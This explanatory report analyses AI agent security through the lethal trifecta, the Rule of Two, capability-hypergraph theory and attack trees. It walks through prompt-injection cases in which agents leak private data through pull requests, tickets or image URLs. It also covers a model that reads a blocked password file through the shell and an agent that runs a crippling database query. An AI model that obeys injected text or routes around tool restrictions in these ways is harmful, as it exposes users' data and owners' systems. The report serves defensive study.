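Anthropic's August 2026 announcement included evidence on that last problem. In a study of 1,053 paid developers, the organisers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of participants refused it. Anthropic published the figure to support its automated alternative, which would have blocked 89% of the commands and, as Willison noted, let 11% through. Although Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, the result is a serious problem for a rule that allows all three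 conditions under human approval.

### What a shell can supply

Neither rule lists code execution. Meta assigns conditions B and C to its coding agent, which generates and runs code across a company's infrastructure. A shell can read private files and send data out. It can also change state if it can write to anything outside a disposable sandbox, and it can supply untrusted input, Meta's condition A, if it can download web pages or software and show the model the results. A shell on an ordinary developer's computer can usually do all of this, so a single tool can complete either combination.

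In November 2025 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Antigravity's file-reading tools blocked access to a file of passwords, so the model read the file with a shell command instead. An owner who checked only the file-reading tools would have thought the model could not read the passwords.

If an agent can run code, injected text can also get it to install an attacker's package, and the program inside can then steal data without the model doing anything further. Willison doubted that Claude Code's automated check could stop attacks such as malicious packages.

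### Testing the rules on four cases

The GitHub leak of 2025 involved the code-hosting site's official tool server, a program that gives an agent tools through the Model Context Protocol. According to Willison, the server could read public issues (bug reports and requests that anyone can file), access private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private material.

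The database company Supabase offered a tool server with the same problem. The security company General Analysis devised a scenario in which a developer's agent reads customers' support tickets and has access to the entire database. In *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, an earlier version of his collection, Willison observed that the agent could also write to a ticket, where the attacker could read the result. This state change served as external communication. Setting the server to read-only would have removed that route.

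The third case, from September 2025, concerns Salesforce's Agentforce, an agent for sales staff. Anyone could submit text through a public enquiry form, and the agent could read the details of other potential customers. Its answers could include images from outside websites, so it could send these details out without a messaging tool. Salesforce restricted the images to approved domains, but its registration of one had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered that domain and showed that the details reached their server.

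| Case | Untrusted input | Private data or sensitive system | Outbound action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub tool server | Public issues | Private repositories | Pull requests |
| Supabase tool server | Support tickets | The whole database | Writing to a ticket |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Public enquiry form | Potential customers' details | Loading an image |
| Cline issue agent | Public issues | A cache shared with the release process | Shell commands |

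Both rules flag the first three agents, which are easy cases because Willison used all of them to illustrate the trifecta. The GitHub and Supabase servers each supplied every condition on their own.

Cline, an open-source coding assistant, is a harder test. In December 2025, its maintainers set up an agent to sort incoming issues on GitHub. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) records that any GitHub user could open an issue and that the agent could run shell commands. The agent's GitHub permissions only let it read the repository and write to issues. Willison (2026) noted that it had no access to the secrets Cline used to publish releases. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) found only one secret directly exposed, a key for Anthropic's models.

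The agent's job shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with a nightly job that held the publishing secrets. Anyone who could run code in the agent's job could tamper with files that the nightly job would use. The agent's own permissions gave it untrusted input and outbound action but almost nothing sensitive, so a developer who looked only at those permissions could easily have placed it among Meta's "lower risk" pairs.

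Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and made it public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of the disclosure, but deleted the wrong publishing token while replacing its credentials. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to release an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed OpenClaw on users' machines without their consent but contained no malicious code. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Khan considered the issue agent the most obvious way in but could not be certain, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* likewise lists the exploit as reported.

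On Ayzenberg's reading of B, the Rule of Two would have flagged this agent because the cache led to a sensitive system, but only if the developer had known about the cache. The trifecta fits this attack less well. The attack chain included the theft of secrets, but the agent that read the untrusted text did not hold them, and the harm to users came from altered software.

Two other cases from 2026 show how hard it is to be sure that an agent lacks outbound action. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork needed approval to send mail anywhere except the user's own inbox, a stricter limit than Meta's suggestion of trusted recipients. But the messages it sent there could contain images loaded from outside websites, so opening one could still leak data.

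Anthropic's Claude chat assistant could not visit web addresses it had made up, a restriction similar to one that Meta suggests for its travel assistant. But Claude could follow links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul used such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic then closed the gap. Neither case contradicts the rules, because all the conditions for a leak were present, although a developer who relied on the restriction would have counted only two.

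### How the rules were derived

None of the rules came from a formal attack tree. Willison generalised his from reported attacks. His post names seventeen affected products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot and two others in the weeks before he wrote. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route data could leave by. These fixes are good evidence that data theft requires external communication, but they are not evidence about other harms, because Willison had collected only cases of data theft.

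Meta cites the trifecta and Chromium's policy as its inspirations and explains the rule through hypothetical agents. It offers no count for agents comparable to the figures behind Chromium's policy. The Chromium team cited a Microsoft finding that about 70% of the vulnerabilities fixed in security updates each year involved memory safety. It also reported that, as of March 2019, only about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical bugs were not obviously due to memory corruption.

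An analyst who writes these rules as AND gates is therefore translating them into a form they were not published in. The gates cannot rule out other dangerous combinations.

### Adoption in 2026

Some developers have turned the trifecta into fixed controls. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests. Injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers, but the setting leaves fewer ways to send data out. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a filter on permissions. For example, an agent that can read the company database automatically loses permission to send external email or make web requests. This rule is stricter than the trifecta because it applies even when the agent reads no untrusted text.

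Official bodies have mostly recommended broader limits. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published guidance advising organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This comes close to removing Meta's B from every agent, whatever else the agent can do.

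One scenario in the guidance resembles the combination that the Rule of Two restricts. A procurement agent has access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The trifecta would not cover this harm, because the attacker doesn't need to steal data.

In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also attributed the danger to a combination, in this case autonomy, tool access and operational privileges. It listed prompt injection as one possible result, whereas Willison and Meta treat exposure to untrusted text as one of the conditions. Meta's rule includes autonomy only through its exception for supervised agents.

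Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued a statement in August. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) summarised the centre's advice as sandboxing, active human oversight, limited access, monitoring and the ability to shut agents down. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reported that the centre was still working towards more formal guidance.

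## Do sets of capabilities that are safe apart stay safe when joined?

If a company reviews two agents separately and approves both, those reviews do not show that the agents are safe when they work together. Cosimo Spera proved a general version of this in March 2026, in a paper that introduced capability hypergraphs, and developed the theory that same month in *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026). The hypergraph paper's central theorem is correct, but two of its other claims contradict its own definitions.

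Spera works at the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent application connected with the framework. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure*, a companion paper by Spera, Agrawal and De Maria (2026), applies the framework to customer service. Spera therefore has a commercial interest in the theory, although readers can check the proofs.

### Capability hypergraphs

A hypergraph is a graph in which a link can join more than two points. In a capability hypergraph, the points are capabilities, and each link is a rule under which an agent that has all the preconditions also gains the effects. For example, the ability to read client files and the ability to send mail might together let an agent disclose client records.

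A rule with several preconditions works like an AND gate in an attack tree, and several rules with the same effect work like an OR gate. An attack tree describes one harm, but a hypergraph can cover many.

Spera builds the theory on four definitions:

- The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything reachable from *A*. Formally, it is the smallest set that contains *A* and to which no rule can add anything.
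- The forbidden set contains the capabilities that a deployment must never reach.
- A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The safe region is the collection of all safe sets.
- A minimal unsafe set is a minimal combination: it becomes safe if it loses any one member. These sets form the boundary of the safe region.

A program computes a closure by starting with *A*, adding the effects of every rule whose preconditions are all present, and repeating this step until nothing changes. An efficient version takes time proportional to *n* + *mk*, where *n* is the number of capabilities, *m* is the number of rules and *k* is the largest number of preconditions in any rule.

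### The proof with three capabilities

The proof needs only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, of which *f* is forbidden. The only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together yield *f*. Three closures settle the question:

| Starting set | Does the rule apply? | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*u*₁} | No, *u*₂ is missing | {*u*₁} | Yes |
| {*u*₂} | No, *u*₁ is missing | {*u*₂} | Yes |
| {*u*₁, *u*₂} | Yes | {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*} | No |

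Here two safe sets join to make an unsafe one, which Spera calls the non-compositionality of safety. The example has two minimal unsafe sets, {*u*₁, *u*₂} and {*f*}. The set {*f*} is included because *f* is itself a capability, and any set that contains it is unsafe. An owner who cannot grant *f* directly can ignore {*f*}.

The accountant's assistant could fail in the same way. One agent might read strangers' enquiries and send replies, while another searches the client files and shows the results on her screen. Neither can leak the files alone, but if they pool their capabilities, they have all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

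Spera also gives an example from a telecoms deployment with twelve capabilities, *c*₁ to *c*₁₂. A billing agent holds *c*₁ to *c*₅, and a payment agent holds *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₁₀. Together, *c*₃ and *c*₁₀ yield *c*₁₂, which a security standard for payment cards forbids. Spera describes both agents as safe alone, but another rule in the same appendix says that *c*₁ yields *c*₃. The payment agent can therefore reach *c*₁₂ without the billing agent. The example would work if the payment agent did not hold *c*₁.

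Security researchers had already found this problem with non-interference, the property that secret inputs don't affect what outsiders can observe. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites McCullough's earlier result that two systems can each have this property but lose it when connected. Spera's claim to the first formal proof applies only to combinations of capabilities.

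*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which agents send messages that become part of each other's context. A system counts as unsafe if any agent ever requests a program from a forbidden list. A system can be unsafe even if every agent in it is safe alone. If the agents have finite limits, a checker can decide whether a system is safe, but the number of steps it may have to examine grows exponentially with the number of agents.

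### Why the rule needs two preconditions

If every rule has a single precondition, anything in the closure of a joined set traces back, one rule at a time, to a single starting capability. That capability belongs to at least one of the original sets, so that set could already reach the same result. Therefore cl(*A* ∪ *B*) = cl(*A*) ∪ cl(*B*), and joining two safe sets cannot produce anything forbidden.

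The hypergraph paper's argument for this conclusion is faulty because it shows only that the joined set can reach everything the separate sets can. The conclusion depends on the converse, that the joined set can reach nothing more, which can be proved by tracing each result back to its source.

Safe sets of capabilities can become unsafe when joined only if some rule has joint preconditions, but the presence of such a rule is not sufficient. Spera writes that any system with such rules will have non-compositional safety, which goes too far because a joint rule may lead only to harmless results. Joining safe sets can produce an unsafe one exactly when at least one minimal unsafe set has two or more members. Splitting such a set in two gives two safe sets whose union is unsafe. If every minimal unsafe set has a single member, any unsafe union contains one of those members, so the original set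 it came from was already unsafe.

### Can adding a capability make a deployment safer?

In Spera's model, adding a capability can't make an unsafe set safe. Rules can require capabilities to be present but not absent, so adding one never shrinks the closure, which is the set of all capabilities reachable under the rules. The model is therefore coherent in Budde and Stoelinga's sense, like an attack tree with only AND and OR gates.

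The assumption is doubtful when the addition is a safeguard. Suppose the accountant installs a tool that checks outgoing mail and stops any message containing client records. If an analyst enters this tool as one more capability, the model cannot represent the protection the tool gives. Spera acknowledges that the theory does not directly cover capabilities that an owner can revoke, rules that work only some of the time, or capabilities whose meaning depends on context.

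An analyst can often avoid this problem by choosing different capabilities. Instead of listing the checker, the analyst lists "send unchecked mail", which the owner takes away by installing the checker. The assumption then holds again, provided the agent cannot bypass the checker.

A model may also not behave as assumed. Wang and colleagues studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent new capabilities. They tested whether models would use certain pairs of skills to download a program and run it. When asked directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 began the attack in all 39 trials and completed both steps in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused.

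A control experiment kept the request the same and varied only the installed skills. Compliance was highest with no skills installed, at 17 of 18 trials. The closure describes what an agent could do with its capabilities, and adding a skill does not shrink it. It does not measure how likely the model is to carry out a harmful request.

### Recognising, finding and listing unsafe sets

The hypergraph paper states that recognising a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, but its own definitions give a polynomial-time method, so the claim could be true only if P = NP. The method tests a set *B* by computing its closure, then computing the closure again with each member left out in turn. *B* is a minimal unsafe set exactly when the first closure contains something forbidden and none of the others do. This takes |*B*| + 1 closures, where |*B*| is the number of members, and each closure takes polynomial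 time.

For {*u*₁, *u*₂}, three closures are enough. The full set reaches *f*, while {*u*₁} and {*u*₂} do not, so the set is minimal.

The proof correctly translates another problem into capability rules, but this does not show that the capability problem is hard, because the other problem is also easy. It asks whether a candidate set is a minimal transversal of a collection of sets, meaning that it includes at least one member of each set and would fail to do so if any of its members were removed. A program can check that the candidate meets every set, then check whether it still does when each member is removed in turn.

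Spera repeats the claim in the Datalog paper and presents it as a corollary of database theory. The same corollary states that checking whether a set is safe takes polynomial time, and recognising that a set *B* is a minimal unsafe set takes only |*B*| + 1 of these checks.

Some related tasks are hard:

| Task | Work required |
|---|---|
| Check whether a deployment is safe | One closure |
| Recognise a minimal unsafe set *B* | \|*B*\| + 1 closures |
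| Find one minimal unsafe set inside an unsafe deployment | At most one closure per capability |
| Find the smallest unsafe set the owner could grant | NP-hard |
| List all minimal unsafe sets | The list can be exponentially long |

To find one minimal unsafe set, a program tests each capability in turn and discards it if the remaining ones are still unsafe together. The result is minimal but not necessarily the smallest unsafe set, because testing the capabilities in a different order can lead to a smaller one.

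In the paper's translation, a set of the original elements is unsafe exactly when it contains at least one element from every set in the collection. Finding the smallest unsafe set is then a standard NP-hard problem, which matches Budde and Stoelinga's result for attack trees with shared steps.

Since the full list can be exponentially long, a fairer test of a listing method is whether its running time is polynomial in the combined size of the input and the list. Spera says the method meets this test, citing work by Eiter and Gottlob on listing minimal transversals. But Spera's paper also calls that listing problem one of the central open problems in database theory. Since the problem is still open, the citation can't prove the claim, though the claim could still be true for other reasons.

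Spera recommends computing the whole list of unsafe sets in advance, then checking whether the pooled capabilities of any group of agents contain one of them. This is fast only if the list is short. An owner who wants to know whether two agents are safe together can avoid the hard problems by computing the closure of their pooled capabilities, which gives the same answer without a list.

### The claim of diminishing returns

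The second error concerns the value of adding capabilities. The hypergraph paper defines the gain from adding a set *B* to a deployment *A* as the number of extra capabilities that become reachable:

gain(*B*) = |cl(*A* ∪ *B*)| − |cl(*A*)|.

It claims that this gain is submodular, which means that adding a capability to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set inside the larger one. The three-capability example disproves this. Starting from nothing, *u*₁ and *u*₂ each gain 1 alone, but together they gain 3 because they also yield *f*. Adding *u*₂ therefore gains 1 without *u*₁ but 2 with it.

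The rule used to prove the central theorem also contradicts this claim. When two capabilities together produce something that neither produces alone, the second adds more when the first is already present. The paper's proof relies on a claimed general theorem about the size of any closure, but this example shows that no such theorem can hold.

The paper uses submodularity to show that a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the capability with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible gain for a given number of additions. Without submodularity, the result can be far worse.

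Suppose an owner may add two capabilities. Each of *w*₁ and *w*₂ unlocks one further capability, for a gain of 2 apiece. Adding *u*₁ or *u*₂ alone gains only 1, but adding both unlocks 100 others, for a total gain of 102. The greedy method chooses *w*₁ and *w*₂ for a total gain of 4, less than 4% of the best result.

This matters for security because Spera proposes an audit report that ranks possible additions by their individual gain, which could put both halves of a powerful combination near the bottom. The report also lists capabilities that would complete a rule, but only for rules missing exactly one precondition, so that list would not show the pair either. The paper also claims the 63% guarantee for defenders who remove rules greedily, based on the same faulty result.

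### What the Datalog translation adds

Datalog is a language of if-then rules that database researchers have studied for decades. Spera translates each capability into a fact and each link of the hypergraph into a rule, such as "if the agent has *u*₁ and *u*₂, then it has *f*". The closure becomes the set of all facts derivable from the rules. The translation also works in reverse for the simple form of Datalog it uses, so the two systems can express exactly the same safety questions.

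Spera notes that logicians already knew that links of this kind correspond to if–then rules. In practice, this makes it possible to use existing database methods such as provenance, which records the starting facts that led to each conclusion. If an audit finds that an agent can reach something forbidden, the record shows which permissions are responsible, and someone else can use it to check the derivation.

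Another method updates earlier conclusions when a rule changes, instead of starting again. This suits deployments where owners often add tools, since one new tool may affect few conclusions. Spera claims to prove that the work saved can grow without limit, but the example in the proof does not show this. The example counts the work of recalculating gains for capabilities that the deployment can already reach, and the definition of the audit report leaves those out.

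The translation still assumes that adding to a deployment never makes it safer. The simple Datalog rules cannot express conditions like "unsafe unless a checker is installed", because adding a fact never cancels a conclusion. Rule-based attack graphs, which security analysts use to search for routes an attacker could take through a network, depend on similar reasoning.

### Joint dependencies in ordinary tasks

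The hypergraph paper also measures how often real tasks have joint preconditions. It examines 900 records of tool use from two public collections: 500 from ToolBench, which covers 49 categories of online services, and 400 from TaskBench, which includes human-checked dependencies. It finds at least one joint dependency in 383 of the 900 records, or 42.6% (95% confidence interval: 39.4% to 45.8%).

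These are ordinary task dependencies, such as a booking tool that might need both a date from one tool and a hotel number from another. The figure supports Spera's argument that a map of one-to-one links misrepresents many tasks, but it doesn't measure how many combinations are dangerous.

In the Datalog paper, Spera presents the 42.6% as a share of sessions in the twelve-capability telecoms deployment, although the records came from the public collections. Spera also treats certain planning errors as cases in which two safe sets joined to reach something forbidden. In the original experiment, these errors occurred when a planning program applied a joint rule before all its preconditions were present. The hypergraph planner made no such errors, but its design guaranteed this, because it waits for every precondition.

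Someone still has to supply the rules. The hypergraph paper proposes learning them from logs. For twelve capabilities and rules with at most two preconditions, it estimates that about 6,600 sessions would be enough to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of the rules are wrong. But the paper's own formula gives about 415,000 sessions, because its main term, *n*²ᵏ, is 12⁴ = 20,736 here and is divided by the 5% error rate. Even with that many sessions, the rules that are wrong could include the dangerous ones, since logs of normal work may contain few attacks.

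### How often safe parts combine dangerously

As Wang and colleagues point out, Spera's theorem shows that dangerous combinations can exist, but not how common they are. To estimate this, they collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and labelled each with up to eight capabilities, such as reading files or making outbound network connections. They defined ten forbidden patterns as the list of unsafe sets. Of the skills, 651 matched no pattern on their own, and these form 211,575 possible pairs.

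An automated scanner flagged 47,075 of these pairs (22.25%) because their combined capabilities matched a pattern. It assigned capabilities by searching for telltale text, which caused many false alarms. A human reviewer, helped by two language models, examined 200 of the matches. After weighting the results by how common each pattern was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of matches were real risks (95% interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

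A pair can match several patterns, so the share of risky pairs is less certain. The researchers made a further assumption about these overlaps and estimated the share at about 4%, or roughly 8,600 pairs. That is far below the scanner's figure, but reviewing one skill at a time would miss all of these pairs.

Checking pairs is not always enough either. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that update their own memory, instructions, skills and tools as they work. In its introductory example, one update adds Bob to a group that may use the company's bank accounts, and another adds a new account. Each update is acceptable alone, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

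The researchers ran a Qwen3-32B agent with neither update, with each update alone, and with both. They counted a failure only if the two updates together caused a violation, the agent was safe in the other three cases, and each update left it able to do its task. They also tested sets of three updates, requiring the agent to be safe with every smaller subset of them.

| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs | Unsafe triples |
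|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

The 18 unsafe triples correspond to minimal unsafe sets with three members, and a reviewer who tested only pairs would have approved them all. The rates vary too much between benchmarks to give a general figure, partly because Zhang and colleagues chose the combinations differently in each. None of the updates came from an attacker. "Safe" here means that the agent committed no violation when the researchers ran it, which is weaker than in Spera's theory, where a safe closure means that no sequence of the listed rules leads to a violation.

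## What have analysts found by drawing attack trees for agents?

Attack trees and capability hypergraphs both depend on someone writing down the steps of an attack and how they combine. Two research teams have done this by hand, each for a particular agent design. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small business that relies on the personal assistant OpenClaw. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) analyses an assistant for patients and clinicians. The teams' trees help explain why some plausible defences fail. Their risk scores are weaker evidence, because they come from expert judgement and neither team tested them by attacking a system.

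### A booking business that uses OpenClaw

MATRA (Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment) is a procedure for analysing one deployment at a time. Van hamme and colleagues demonstrated it on an invented business, using OpenClaw's documented features and default settings. In the example, a solo developer sells an online booking platform and runs OpenClaw on a personal workstation. The developer instructs OpenClaw through the messaging app Telegram, and it also reads and answers customers' support emails.

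The agent has a shell, a browser, file tools and a long-term memory. It can use the shell to query the production database, which holds all the customer records, bookings and invoices. Its workspace contains the platform's source code and a file of passwords and keys. OpenClaw doesn't sandbox any of this by default.

The analysis starts from what the owner could lose. Van hamme and colleagues list seven assets: the credentials, the messaging accounts, the workspace files, the agent's memory and conversation history, the agent application itself, the database, and the platform's users. The users count as an asset because an attacker who controls the agent could send them fraudulent messages in the developer's name. For each asset, the method asks how badly a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would hurt the business. The answers lead to nine scenarios:

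| Scenario | Harm |
|---|---|
| IS1 | An attacker obtains the API keys |
| IS2 | The agent sends unauthorised messages to customers or contacts |
| IS3 | Source code or secrets leak |
| IS4 | An attacker plants false entries in the agent's memory |
| IS5 | Heavy database queries disrupt bookings and payments |
| IS6 | An attacker steals customer records |
| IS7 | A configuration change weakens the security controls |
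| IS8 | Booking or invoice records become corrupted |
| IS9 | Messages from the agent trick customers into giving up their credentials |

Van hamme and colleagues rate the business impact as Moderate for IS4 and High for the other eight. They consider four possible causes: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider, and an accident.

### From a harm down to its basic steps

Each scenario is the root of a tree with three levels below it. The first level contains two objectives, joined by an AND gate. In a data theft, for example, the attacker must both manipulate the model's behaviour and get the data out. The next level contains techniques, such as indirect prompt injection. The bottom level contains the basic steps, which Van hamme and colleagues call attack vectors, such as an injection through a support email. The techniques and vectors under an objective are alternatives.

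The techniques come from published catalogues of threats to AI systems, including those of the software security foundation OWASP and the research organisation MITRE. An analyst finds the vectors by checking a diagram of how data moves through the deployment for every place where a known technique could apply.

The second objective depends on the harm. For damage to records it is an unauthorised action, and for a disruption it is excessive use of resources. In the trees for accidents, unexpected model behaviour replaces deliberate manipulation.

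The theft tree has no separate objective for reading the records because the deployment has already given the agent access to the database. In the lethal trifecta, access to private data is a separate condition. Leaving this step out keeps the tree small, but it also leaves out an obvious defence, since the owner could prevent the theft by cutting the agent off from customer records.

### The theft of customer records

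In scenario IS6, a malicious customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. If the injection works, the agent looks up other customers' records and sends them out, all in a single turn.

An analyst scores the scenario by giving each basic step two ratings, each Low, Moderate or High. Capability fit compares the attacker's skill with the skill the step requires. Residual success is the chance the step works despite existing controls. A lookup table combines the two ratings into a likelihood for the step.

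An objective takes the highest likelihood among its steps, because the attacker will choose the easiest one. The scenario takes the lowest likelihood among its objectives, because the attacker needs to achieve both objectives. A second table combines the scenario's likelihood with its impact to give the risk. When the impact is High, the risk is 3 for a Low likelihood, 6 for Moderate and 9 for High.

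Van hamme and colleagues describe four routes by which the data could leave. The table gives the residual success of each:

| Route out | Default | Isolated container | Container and two further controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network command in the shell | High | Low | Low |
| Email | High | High | Low |
| Image that Telegram loads automatically | High | High | Low |
| Link that the developer must click | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
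| **Reported risk** | **9** | **9** | **3** |

By default, the injection objective and the best route out are both rated High. The lower of the two ratings is therefore High, and the risk is 9, the maximum.

Running the agent's commands in a container, a kind of sandbox, with no network connection closes the first route but leaves the risk at 9. OpenClaw runs only its shell and file tools inside the container. The email tool runs outside it, so the agent can still email the stolen data. The agent can also reply to the developer with an image whose web address contains the data. Telegram sends the data to the attacker's server when it loads the image.

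The two further controls are a list of permitted email recipients and a filter that removes or rewrites suspicious web addresses in the agent's replies. With these in place, every route out is rated Low and the reported risk falls to 3. The injection objective stays High because reading customers' emails is part of the agent's job.

None of the three controls would lower the score on its own, since each leaves at least one good route open. The finding about the container depends on which tools run inside it, not on estimates of likelihood, and anyone with a copy of OpenClaw can check which tools those are.

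The final score of 3 is less well supported. Van hamme and colleagues note that the browser also runs outside the container. As they describe the two further controls, neither would stop the agent from leaking the data by opening an attacker's web page with the data in the address, so the browser would need its own restriction.

The agent reaches the database through the shell, and a shell in a container without a network connection cannot normally reach a database on another machine. Van hamme and colleagues assume that the database stays accessible, which would require a special arrangement. Without one, the container would prevent the theft but also much of the agent's useful work.

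### Two other ways to harm the same database

In scenario IS5, a competitor hides an instruction in a web page that the agent reads when the developer sends it to look something up online. The agent follows the instruction and runs a query that pairs every booking with every other booking, which uses up the database's capacity and takes the booking platform down for all customers. Both objectives are rated High, so the risk is 9. Van hamme and colleagues report that the risk falls to 3 if the database limits the running time of queries, rejects expensive ones in advance and caps the number of connections.

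The published rules do not clearly cover this attack, in which the query changes no records and sends nothing out. Read literally, Meta's Rule of Two would permit an agent that reads web pages and queries a production database, since it meets only two conditions (untrusted input and access to a sensitive system), yet those two capabilities are enough here to stop the business from operating.

Scenario IS8 needs no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid query but leaves out the condition that the bookings be unpaid, so it also cancels paid ones. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment system tries to refund completed transactions, and the revenue reports are wrong.

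This happens only if the model produces a harmful query and the database carries it out. Van hamme and colleagues rate the first step Moderate and the second High, which gives a risk of 6. A read-only database account lowers the risk to 3, because the database then rejects every change.

A read-only account would also stop the agent from cancelling the bookings the developer wanted cancelled. Van hamme and colleagues suggest instead that a person confirm each change before the database makes it permanent.

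The two harms need different controls. A read-only account doesn't prevent the heavy query, because that query only reads data, and a time limit does little against the mistaken cancellation, which may finish in an instant. The isolated container helps with neither, assuming the agent can still use the database. The trees are useful because they show which objective each control affects.

### Checking the scores against the lookup tables

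The reported scores do not all follow easily from MATRA's own tables. This is the table that combines the two ratings into a likelihood:

| Capability fit | Low residual success | Moderate residual success | High residual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

Capability fit comes from another table. The fit is High if the attacker's capability at least matches the skill the step needs, Moderate if the capability falls one level short, and Low if it falls two levels short.

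For the theft, the likelihood of the main routes out must start at High and end at Low, and only the middle row of the table allows both. Because the malicious customer has low capability, that row applies only if each route requires moderate skill. But Van hamme and colleagues write that the attack needs no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message with embedded instructions. If a route needs only low skill, the bottom row applies, so the likelihood falls no further than Moderate and the risk is 6 instead of 3.

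The same problem is clearer with the heavy query. The competitor has moderate capability, so a fall to Low is possible only if the query requires high skill, but a query that joins a table to itself is not hard to write. If the skill rating is any lower, the risk after the controls is again 6.

The bottom row is strange because a step that is easy for the attacker has a likelihood of at least Moderate, however effective the control is. The table therefore cannot record that an easy route is completely closed.

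For accidents, the inherent chance of the error replaces capability fit, and the result can't be higher than that chance. Without this cap, a Moderate chance of error and a High residual success would give High, and the mistaken cancellation would start at 9. Taking the lower of the two ratings, instead of using the table, reproduces both reported scores.

The impact rating for the accident is also questionable. Van hamme and colleagues rate deliberate corruption of the database High but accidental corruption Moderate. Their method gives each scenario the highest rating from any cause, so the accident receives the rating for an attack. If it were rated Moderate, the accident would score 4 by default and 2 with the read-only account.

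The controls still reduce the risk in all three scenarios, but these problems affect how much they reduce it. That amount matters to an owner deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### What the highest and lowest ratings leave out

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact. If an attacker has five independent paths, each with a 30% chance of success, the calculation uses only the best path and gives 30%. The chance that at least one path works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

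The calculation can also overstate the attacker's chance of success. If two objectives are independent and each has a 50% chance of success, the attacker achieves both only 25% of the time, but the calculation gives the lower of the two figures, which is 50%. To compensate for the first error, where the calculation understates the chance, Van hamme and colleagues advise readers to consider all feasible routes as well as the easiest one, but they leave a formal way of combining the routes to future work.

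Shared steps, at least, cause no double counting here, because the higher or lower of a rating and itself is the same rating.

Van hamme and colleagues conclude from these results that limiting what the agent can do is more effective than filtering what it reads. Their ratings partly assume this conclusion, because no control lowers the rated chance of injection. Any improvement therefore has to come from the other objective. The assumption is reasonable, since no known filter eliminates injection. But an analyst who was more confident that the model would resist injection could rate it as less likely, which would also lower the score.

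### An assistant for patients and clinicians

The assistant in Nagaraja and Bahsi's study is also a model of a typical system rather than a real product. It answers medical questions using patients' health records. An agent layer called the orchestrator plans each task and calls outside services, such as translators and medical knowledge bases.

Nagaraja and Bahsi drew an attack–defence tree for each of three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and disrupting access to the system. They took the threats from their own earlier review of the design, which covered both threats from the same OWASP and MITRE catalogues and ordinary network attacks.

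In nearly every path in the trees, the attacker first gains a foothold, such as a stolen session key, and then carries out the attack itself. Countermeasures can attach to either stage. A countermeasure makes a step harder but does not delete it from the tree, so an imperfect filter is not treated as a complete defence.

The scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. Its exploitability formula is

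*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*.

The four factors stand for how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a legitimate user has to do something. For a low-complexity attack over the internet that requires no privileges or user action, the standard weights give 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the highest possible value.

Nagaraja and Bahsi score each step by finding a publicly recorded vulnerability that resembles it and using that vulnerability's factors. An OR gate takes the highest score among its children, while an AND gate and the sequence of foothold and attack take the lowest. They add the severity of the harm only at the root, so a step that serves several goals has the same exploitability in each.

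For prompt injection aimed at medical procedures, the tree has five possible footholds:

- control of a user's computer (3.89);
- control of a user's account (2.84);
- a malicious user (2.84);
- interception of the web session (2.22);
- a stolen session key (2.07).

The easiest option and the injection each score 3.89 for exploitability, so the path does too. Adding 3.60 for the harm gives 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5 out of 10.

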